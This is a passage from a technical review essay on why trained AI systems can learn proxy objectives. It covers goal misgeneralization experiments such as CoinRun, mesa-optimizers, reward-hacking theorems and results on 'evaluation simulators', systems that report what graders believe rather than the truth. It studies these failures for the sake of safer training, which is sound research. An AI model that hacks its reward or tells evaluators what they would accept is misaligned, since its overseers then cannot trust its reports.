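# Inductive bias and the selection of proxy objectives by optimizers

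## When several objectives fit the same training

Most machine-learning systems learn from a score. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the score is a reward, and an optimizer (usually some form of gradient descent) adjusts the system's internal numbers, or weights, to increase it. The reward depends on what the system does, regardless of why. Several objectives can therefore explain the same rewarded behaviour, and training can produce a system that pursues a proxy for what its designers wanted. Researchers disagree about how an optimizer settles on one objective over another, and about whether anyone can predict the result without studying the particular learner's biases.

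In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. A program generated varied levels, so memorising a few routes would not have worked, but in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it and carried on to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles on the way.

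A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, here screen pixels into moves. The intended objective is what the designers want the trained system to pursue, including in situations it never met in training. Here, it is to get the coin. "Go right" is a proxy objective. Pursuing it produces nearly the same behaviour as pursuing the intended objective in training, but different behaviour elsewhere. A proxy policy behaves as if it pursued a proxy objective, whatever happens inside the network. Moving the coin was a distribution shift, a change in the mix of situations between training and later use. Each level with a moved coin is a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy lowers reward under the intended objective.

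The training reward did not favour "go right" over "get the coin", because both earned full reward. More generally, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of the weights can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training reaches, they write, depends on inductive bias and on random effects, such as the starting weights. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner reach one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well.

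"Go right" is only one interpretation of the agent's behaviour. The agent might instead have been heading for the tall wall that the coin used to lie beside. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so one training process had produced two different proxies. The researchers attributed this to different inductive biases in the two parts. They may well be right, but the parts also learn from different error signals, which could also explain the difference.

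The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. However, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in other games that a small share of situations that distinguish the objectives may not be enough.

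### When the reward is right and when it is wrong

CoinRun is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations although the training reward was correct. With a misspecified reward, by contrast, the reward itself favors something the designers did not want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives an example from earlier work. Human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked like a grasp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", and uses the coin agent to illustrate the latter.

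Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward usually distinguishes reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization. The claw's trick earned high marks from the supervisors, which is a sign of misspecification, while running past a coin earns nothing. Langosco and colleagues point out that the two can still look alike from outside when designers use a proxy as the reward and it works well in training but fails afterwards.

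"Competent" also needs a definition, because a system can fail in a new environment by simply breaking. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of a reward function or by an unoptimised rule. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent gets low reward in the new environment and the goal-directed explanation fits its path better. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability of the goal-directed explanation as 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

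Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't require reinforcement learning. It applies when a model in a new setting has the abilities that the intended objective requires, but its behaviour fits some other objective. In one of their cases, the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns by first asking the user for their values. When it was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, its output was a request for the value of 6.

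Most of the formal results below concern correct rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable even in distinguishing situations, and Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, train a simulated mouse that is rewarded only for reaching the cheese. Work on language models tends to mix the two faults, because people and automated graders make mistakes. Ngo and colleagues expect that supervisors who sometimes reward answers because of false beliefs will reinforce an objective of being convincing, which is misspecification. They also expect some accidental correlations between reward and features of the environment to survive large training runs even when the reward is correct.

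*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains two theorems about a model in which an AI system answers questions and an evaluator marks the answers. An honest system reports its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" reports whatever the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal for the training score under all changes to the environment is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would err elsewhere, a training method that does not discriminate among fully capable systems may produce either the simulator or the honest system. In this second case, inductive bias can influence which one results.

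### What the training score leaves open

Three years before the CoinRun paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that something like its result should happen. They considered a narrower case, in which a trained network itself runs a search, comparing possible plans and picking those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call the training process the base optimizer and the reward or loss it optimizes the base objective. The searching network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective inside it is the mesa-objective. Programmers can choose the base objective but cannot write the mesa-objective directly. It is whichever objective the search over weights found to perform well.

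The same five authors published the part of the paper on this mismatch as a forum post, evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub is Evan Hubinger's screen name). It condenses the relation between the two objectives into one line:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

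Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy. The left-hand part describes training, which looks for the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, and the right-hand part describes a network that works out the best policy for its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in the training situations get the same score, even if they would lead to different policies elsewhere.

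In their toy example, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else can light the lamp, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so scoring cannot tell them apart. The timing of the reward could distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, but selection on behaviour cannot use that information.

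Shah and colleagues later demonstrated a similar case in a trained agent. The agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields as protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it any reward. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

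A mesa-objective can differ from the base objective in several ways and still score well in training, and evhub and colleagues classify these differences using the example of a cleaning robot.

- **Proxy alignment.** The robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors, or to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. Either gives clean floors in training. Later the sweeper scatters its dust so as to sweep it up again, and the dust collector discovers the soil in a potted plant.
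- **Approximate alignment.** The network cannot represent the base objective exactly and carries a near copy, with some error.
- **Suboptimality alignment.** The robot's objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it has the false belief that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well because it is mistaken.

CoinRun resembles proxy alignment. Suboptimality alignment is odder because the good behaviour can stop without any change in the environment. The robot only has to correct its belief, so an improvement in its abilities exposes the fault.

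Strictly, the classification applies only to networks that search over plans. A policy can be a proxy policy without optimizing anything, just as a bottle cap, in Hubinger and colleagues' example, keeps water in a bottle. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not show mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 point about selection still applies to CoinRun. Training scores behaviour, so it determines only behaviour, and only in the situations it covered.

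### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

If "get the coin" and "go right" score the same in training, the scores give no reason to expect the proxy, "go right", over the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training situations must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. They add that these conditions are weak enough for almost any realistic task to meet, and that meeting them does not guarantee the failure. They say the rest depends on inductive bias, and they make two suggestions about which objectives it favors.

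Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a proxy because it rests on features that are simpler or easier for the network to pick up, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often than it receives the true reward. Their example of density is a maze with keys and chests, where each chest takes one key to open and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and collecting them was nearly as good an objective as opening chests. When the proportions were reversed, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, though half the keys were now useless. Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2010 observation by Singh and colleagues that an agent with limited experience or computing power will often earn *more* of the true reward if it trains on a proxy,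 which would make the proxy helpful until the situation changes.

Evhub and colleagues also argue that proxies save computation. A system that pursued the base objective directly would have to work out, each time, how its options bear on that objective. A system with good proxies built in can skip that step and put the effort into better plans. Their example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans who care about food, pain and company. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Proxies may also be shorter to describe. Many more proxies than correct objectives fit the training, so at least one proxy is likely to have a shorter description than any correct objective. They think that a penalty on running time would make mesa-optimizers rarer, but would make those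 that did arise more prone to proxies.

Most of this is argument. The CoinRun result is consistent with it, but if the only evidence that "go right" is easier to learn is that the agent learned it, the claim explains very little. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to a test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had belonged to the same object throughout training, so neither could have given denser reward or made planning noticeably easier than the other. That leaves some tendency of this network to use colour, which nobody could have predicted from the reward or the mazes.

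### What "independent of the algorithm" can mean

Predicting that a network will favour colour over shape would require facts about the network. Other predictions require fewer such facts, and some researchers describe theirs as independent of the learning algorithm, though they use that phrase for claims of quite different strength.

The most modest version fixes the architecture and lets the optimizer vary. Elliott and colleagues make roughly this kind of claim. They show that an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it as evidence comes in, trades regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) against the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The theorem depends on the network's design, because the coefficient depends on how weights translate into policies. It includes no update rule, but that does not mean it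 holds for every update rule. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the underlying theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the noisy small-batch method in everyday use. Elliott and colleagues list the exact relation between the two kinds of learning as an open problem, and their evidence for a connection is experimental.

A more ambitious claim would also hold for any architecture and any prior, meaning the weight a learner gives to each solution before it sees the data. The argument from limited computation is an attempt at such a claim. If tracing the link from toes to offspring takes a lot of computation, it does so for every learner with a limited budget. Friedl and colleagues have a general lemma that looks similar. If the training situations fit two objectives that diverge badly elsewhere, then any training method that could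 output any of the fully capable agents could output one that pursues the wrong objective. The lemma covers every architecture and algorithm that meets this condition, but a method with a strong inductive bias does not meet it, because the bias rules out some capable agents. The lemma therefore leaves open the main question, which is whether the bias rules out the agents that pursue the wrong objective.

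The strongest version applies to any policy that scores well on the given objective and data, regardless of how the policy was produced. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider all approximately optimal policies, meaning those that score within a margin epsilon of the best. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the situations that distinguish the proxy from the given objective make up at most a fraction epsilon of training, this set contains a policy that fully pursues the proxy once deployed.

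Such a result doesn't show how likely failure is. The researchers state that they characterise the possibility of failure "rather than modeling inductive bias", and training may nearly always pick a good policy from a set that contains a bad one. The same kind of reasoning can also give a guarantee. If *no* policy in the set fails, then no inductive bias can make training fail, as long as training gets within the margin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee of this sort for a different training objective, minimising worst-case regret.

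The strongest kind of claim, applied to CoinRun, would have shown the designers that their levels could not rule out "go right", but not that they should expect it. That warning may be enough for someone designing a training set, but not for someone who wants to know what a particular finished model has learned, and much of the disagreement between the views comes from this difference in purpose. Those who reason from the objective and data alone get general results, but only about what is possible. Those who argue from the limits of learners, or from the number of unintended objectives that fit, aim to show what is likely across all architectures, and they have to defend some assumption about learners to do so. The theory behind the local learning coefficient makes predictions only for a given network. Some researchers doubt that even this is attainable, because they think the order of training,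 or an accident early on, can decide which of two equally good solutions the network learns.

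## The view that objective and data alone show what can go wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove results about faulty rewards without assuming anything about the route an optimizer takes through the possible policies. They leave the learner out of the analysis because, they argue, researchers understand optimization in deep reinforcement learning poorly and its results are often erratic. Better optimization can also change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. A forecast based on behaviour in earlier training runs would probably have missed that.

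A result that covers every policy with a good score avoids this problem. Designers can use it before choosing an architecture, and it remains true if they later replace the optimizer. To apply it, they need only the reward, the mix of training situations, and an estimate of how close training gets to the best possible score.

### Rare situations and the margin for error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat an environment as a collection of levels, such as maze layouts, and let a policy act differently in each. In their main example, a mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training. The intended objective is to reach the cheese, and the proxy objective is to reach the corner.

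They classify levels by how much return on the intended objective a policy can lose by optimizing the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the mouse loses no reward by seeking the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the intended objective. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy may still do well on such a level. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a corner-seeking mouse might collect it by luck. When C is above zero, some levels belong to neither class, because optimizing the proxy there can lose some return but never more than C.

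A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

Their Theorem 1 applies when returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy within ε of the best training score. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy π within that margin is optimal for the proxy in deployment and also satisfies

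$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon, \qquad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \beta C$$

Here V is the expected return on the intended objective and V* is the best achievable value.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy behaves optimally for the proxy in every level, and in the C-distinguishing levels it chooses a proxy-optimal behavior that loses more than C. By definition, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. In the C-distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole range of returns, and these levels make up only α of training, so the training loss is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment the policy loses more than C in a share β of levels, and therefore more than βC overall.

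Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, C is 0.5 and β is 1, and a perfect policy would earn 1 in every level. The corner-seeking mouse earns full return in 99% of training levels. Even if it earns nothing in the rest, its training score is 0.99, which is within the 0.02 margin. In deployment every level is C-distinguishing, so its score falls below 0.5.

A mouse that always seeks the cheese but fails to find it in 2% of levels, whatever the layout, would score 0.98 in both training and deployment. This mouse and the corner-seeker are both within the margin, but the corner-seeker scores higher in training, so choosing by training score would select the wrong mouse.

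An α of at most ε is sufficient for such a policy to exist, but it isn't necessary. If corner-seeking incurs a loss of 0.6 in each C-distinguishing level, full corner-seeking has a training loss of 0.6 times α, which stays within a margin of 0.02 until α exceeds about 0.033. Above that, a mouse can still stay within the margin by seeking the corner in only some of those levels. At an α of 0.05, it could do so in two thirds of them and lose exactly 0.02.

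Designers can use the same arithmetic to set an upper limit on the damage. If deployment changes only the share of C-distinguishing levels, and not the mix of levels within each class, no policy within the training margin can lose more than εβ/α in deployment. With ε at 0.02 and β at 1, the limit is 0.4 when α is 0.05 and 0.1 when α is 0.2. When α is 0.01, the limit is 2, which rules nothing out on a scale from 0 to 1.

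More training reduces ε, which can help only when α is above zero. When α is zero, as in the original CoinRun levels, even a policy with a perfect training score may pursue the proxy.

### When every label was correct

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers could train on distinguishing levels if they found them. Friedl and colleagues study a problem in which designers often cannot do this, because they cannot check the answers that would distinguish the two objectives. The designers want a system that honestly reports what it believes, even about things hidden from them. In one example, the system reads weather reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but no instrument records it, so the training reward cannot depend on it directly.

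They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of facts, decisions and rewards in which arrows run from causes to effects. A distribution shift changes how some of the facts are produced, as when a wind gauge jams and always reads zero. They define an agent as something that supplies a policy for each possible shift. An agent is robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under each one.

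A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two reward functions if both have exactly the same optimal policies under every shift available in training. This is stricter than the condition in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, which allows a small share of exceptions. The second reward function "substantially diverges" from the first if, under some other shift, every policy optimal for the second does very badly on the first. Friedl and colleagues do not quantify "very badly".

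These definitions make the paper's general lemma, Lemma 1, easy to prove. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal for the wrong reward function under every shift is also optimal for the right one under all the training shifts, so it counts as fully capable there. A training method that might produce any fully capable agent might therefore produce this one.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to grading answers. One reward function rewards the true answer, and the other rewards the answer that the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both functions give the same rewards there. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A system could learn to predict whether code is correct, or it could learn to predict the engineer's label. These two systems would behave differently only on code with faults too subtle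 for the engineer to notice. The second system, an evaluation simulator, would pass that code. More correct labels on easy code would not remove the ambiguity.

The developers might respond by adding the difficult code to the training set and asking the same engineer to mark it. That would make things worse, because the engineer would now make mistakes in training. If the mistakes follow a pattern, Theorem 5.1 applies and every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. For example, if the engineer always passes one kind of bug, a system gets more reward by passing it too. But if one label in ten is wrong at random, the true answer is still the best guess about the label, and honesty is still optimal.

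Theorem 5.1 is unusual among these results because it implies that no fully capable agent is honest, whatever the learner's inductive bias, but it applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. If the engineer's learnable mistakes affect 1% of the training questions, an honest system loses only about 0.01 by answering truthfully, so training that gets within 0.02 of the best score could still produce it. The learner's bias therefore matters in any realistic training run, because the margin allows an honest policy, much as the margin in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem allows a proxy policy.

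According to the abstract of Friedl and colleagues' paper, no strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. Theorem 5.2 supports a weaker claim, because it covers only strategies that are "indifferent" between capable agents. The appendix defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. An architecture that always led to honesty would therefore count as indifferent until somebody established that it did. The theorem is best understood as a claim about what developers are entitled to believe. Correct labels alone don't entitle them to believe that their system is honest, but good evidence about the learner's bias might.

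### When the reward itself is wrong

In Theorem 5.1 the training reward is faulty, and Skalse and colleagues examine such faults in general. They compare a true reward with a proxy reward, a faulty or simplified reward that designers actually optimize. Training on a proxy reward is a case of misspecification, whereas the mouse pursued a proxy objective even though its reward was correct.

They define two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if some pair of policies π and π′ in the set satisfies

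$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. A designer who switched from π′ to π would then see the proxy return rise while the true return fell. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can ever make things worse.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, at least when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

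That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten would earn 0.9 on the two-room proxy and 1.9 in true reward. One that always cleans only the attic would earn 1 on both, so the proxy would rank it higher even though its true reward is lower. When the robot could not randomise, cleaning the attic alone tied on the proxy with cleaning both the attic and the kitchen. Cleaning the attic slightly less often in the second policy breaks that tie in favour of the worse policy.

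Skalse and colleagues prove that, for almost any two reward functions, some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They call a pair unhackable if no such change exists. Their Theorem 1 covers any set of policies with some "volume", meaning roughly that the action probabilities of some policy in it can all vary a little without leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or if both rank all the policies identically. (The abstract mentions only the first exception.) This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a fixed direction of increase in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other.

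The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, because the set of all policies within ε of the best proxy return also has volume. On the two-room proxy, a robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen earns the maximum of 2, and its true reward is also 2. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99 times in 100, earns 1.99 on the proxy and 2.99 in true reward. Both are nearly optimal for the proxy, but the one with much lower true reward scores higher on it.

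Hackability is a very sensitive test, though, and Skalse and colleagues write that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". If the proxy values the kitchen at 0.99 and the other rooms at 1, the pair is still hackable, because a carefully chosen mixture of actions will expose the difference. Yet a robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score. Skalse and colleagues admit that these are mostly harmless, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident.

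Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the proxy with the kitchen at 0.99 is not hackable. On the two-room proxy, a robot that skips the kitchen earns a true reward of 2, so that proxy would be hackable if the reference policy earned 2.5 and the correlation held. This definition is closer to what designers fear, but it concerns the policy that is best for the proxy, and training may stop well short of that policy.

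Designers often learn the reward from examples instead of writing it down, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that such learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. Low average error on the examples does little to prevent hacking. Suppose a system chooses among 100 actions that are equally common in the data. The learned reward is exact for 99 of them but assigns 1 to the last, whose true value is 0, so the average error is only 0.01. If the best of the other actions is worth 0.9, a system that maximises the learned reward picks the misjudged action and gets 0 instead of 0.9. The average error weights each action by its frequency in the data, but the optimizer picks the action with the highest learned reward, however rare that action is. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

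For some faulty rewards, we can prove that optimization leads to a bad outcome, not only that a bad policy exists. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which several valuable features of the world compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them. Any series of changes that converges on the proxy's maximum pushes every uncounted feature to its lowest possible value. If an uncounted feature were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. The proof requires no assumption about the optimizer's route except that it converges on the maximum.

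Whether this does harm depends on where the process starts. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources allow any combination in which 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty is at most 20, and neither can fall below zero. Maximising happiness brings it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero. If both start at 3, the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

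Neth proposes a condition, "Actual Balance", that separates the two cases. Some uncounted feature must be above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state that minimises this feature must be worse than the start. When this holds, every optimizer that converges ends up doing harm. The objective and the constraints then determine the outcome, with no assumption about the optimizer except that it converges. However, the result concerns only the long run, and Neth accepts that predicting how soon the harm comes would require substantive assumptions about the optimization process. Real training runs are finite, and one that stops early may end while the true value is still rising.

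### Whether training finds the bad policy

The theorems about correct rewards show even less about where training ends up. They prove only that a bad policy exists among those that score well, not that training will find it.

The sets of policies in these proofs are also very large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let a policy act differently in every level, and Friedl and colleagues let an agent supply a separate policy for every shift, so what a policy does in one situation doesn't constrain what it does in another. This makes the proofs easy, but it also means they apply to much more than proxies. If the mouse stood still in the C-distinguishing levels instead of seeking the corner, its training loss would still be at most α. A mouse that finds the cheese in 99% of levels and freezes or walks in circles in the rest is therefore also within the margin.

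Nobody expects training to produce the mouse that freezes, and the agent in CoinRun didn't freeze when the coin moved. Corner-seeking is more worrying than freezing because networks tend to carry a rule over from one situation to the next, and "go to the corner" is a rule that would carry over. That claim about learners enters the theorem when somebody chooses the proxy, which the proof takes as given. I think this reliance on a claim about learners is the view's most serious weakness as an account of how proxies arise, although it doesn't affect the truth of any theorem.

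The size of the danger is also hard to estimate from the theorem. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, distinguishing levels had to make up about 1% of the training levels for ordinary training to avoid the failure in one game, and about 10% in two others. The theorem could explain this difference only if training came much closer to the best score in the first game, and designers rarely know the best score well enough to measure how close training came.

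Defenders of the approach can reply that a safety guarantee has to cover every policy that training might return. The claim that a good training score makes a system safe applies to all policies with good scores, so one unsafe policy with a good score refutes it, however unlikely training is to find that policy. Designers who answer that their network would never learn such a policy then need to give an argument about their network. Positive guarantees for unhackable rewards and for minimax regret are also claims about all policies that score well.

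The reply is sound, but such guarantees are hard to get. Skalse and colleagues prove that no useful unhackable pairs exist once the set of policies has volume. Such pairs do exist for every finite set that contains policies with different visit frequencies, including the set of all policies that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization, or else stop optimizing reward functions. To judge whether such a limit is tight enough, designers need to know which policies their training can reach, and the approach was meant to work without that knowledge of the learner.

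A guarantee also does little to help compare two training sets that both fall short of it. In CoinRun, a policy that ignores the coin can score perfectly on the original levels. If reaching the coin scores 1 and missing it scores 0, the same policy still comes within about 0.02 of the best score when 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin. Unless training gets closer to the best score than that, neither training set rules the policy out, yet in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, including the randomized levels made the failure much rarer.

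## The view that proxies win because learners are limited

The theorems about correct rewards show that a proxy policy can score almost as well as the best policy. Some researchers make the stronger claim that an agent with limited information, time or computing power can earn more of the true reward by pursuing a proxy than by pursuing the true reward itself. If so, an optimizer that keeps whatever scores best can select a proxy even if it has no bias toward proxies.

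Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a designer who wants a chess program to win as often as possible. The designer may get more wins by also rewarding the capture of the opposing queen, which gives the program more frequent feedback. A program that could calculate every game to its end would not need the extra reward.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea by separating two functions that a single reward usually serves. In their framework, a fitness function F measures how well the agent's life went by the standard of the designer, or of natural selection. A reward function r guides the agent's learning during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

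$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here A is the agent, R_A is the set of reward functions it could have, E is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is the history of the agent's life. The agent keeps the same learning algorithm, with the same weaknesses, throughout the search. Since R_A includes a reward that equals fitness, the optimal reward can never do worse than that one, and the experiments measured how much better it could do.

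One experiment used a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. Food escaped from a box almost as soon as the agent opened it, so the agent had to eat at once. Only eating counted as fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning values to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes.

In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function still encouraged the agent to open them, because it penalised hunger by 0.01 while a box was half-open and by 0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore practised opening boxes and had learned the route by the time food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas an agent with the best purely fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one.

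This search is about as close to an unbiased outer optimizer as an experiment can get, because the researchers compared the reward functions by fitness alone. However, it was unbiased only among the functions they chose to test, and they let those functions depend on the state of the boxes partly so that a reward for playing with the boxes could emerge.

The other experiment used a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. It planned with a model learned from experience, but the model kept no record of where the agent had just looked. Each reward function was a weighted sum of rewards for eating and novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last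 took the same action in the same state.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, so it usually got stuck. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, which made the agent search the corridors systematically. The reward still needed some weight on eating, because otherwise the agent would have eaten worms only for the novelty.

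The novelty reward helped the corridor agent by changing which policy was optimal under its faulty model, not just by speeding up learning. Designers can add "shaping rewards", which give an agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is optimal. Singh and colleagues point out that these could not have fixed the agent, because the policy that was optimal for eating under that model was the one that got stuck.

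### Relaxing the limits

If proxies help because agents are limited, the benefit should disappear as the limits do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in the same corridors in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They let the agent see the worm, varied its planning depth from 0 to 9 steps, and searched for the best reward separately at each depth.

At planning depth 0, the agent moved randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more, it could foresee a meal from any square, so a reward only for eating was already optimal. The best internal reward helped only between these extremes, where at some depths it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

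Better memory also reduces the need for a proxy. When the worm was hidden, the agent with the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. An agent that remembered which corridor ends it had checked ate about 115. The proxy made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward separate from the designer's, and *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists this as an established result. If an agent gets the highest achievable return by pursuing the designer's reward, no other reward can raise that return, though another objective might equal it, as "go right" does in the original CoinRun levels. The argument from limits therefore explains why selection might prefer a proxy to the intended objective, but removing the limits would not make selection prefer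 the intended one.

Bratman and colleagues also point out that the earlier experiments ignored the computation needed to find a good reward. They use "weak mitigation" for cases where a better reward exists, and "strong mitigation" for cases where a designer with a fixed amount of computation does better by using part of it to search for a better reward. They report strong mitigation in some small test environments and in the board game Othello.

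The search need not be exhaustive either. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that gradually improves the reward while the agent is running. Sorg reports that in several environments this method produced better agents than the designer's reward did. So at least two quite different outer optimizers have selected rewards that differ from the designer's.

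### Evolved tastes

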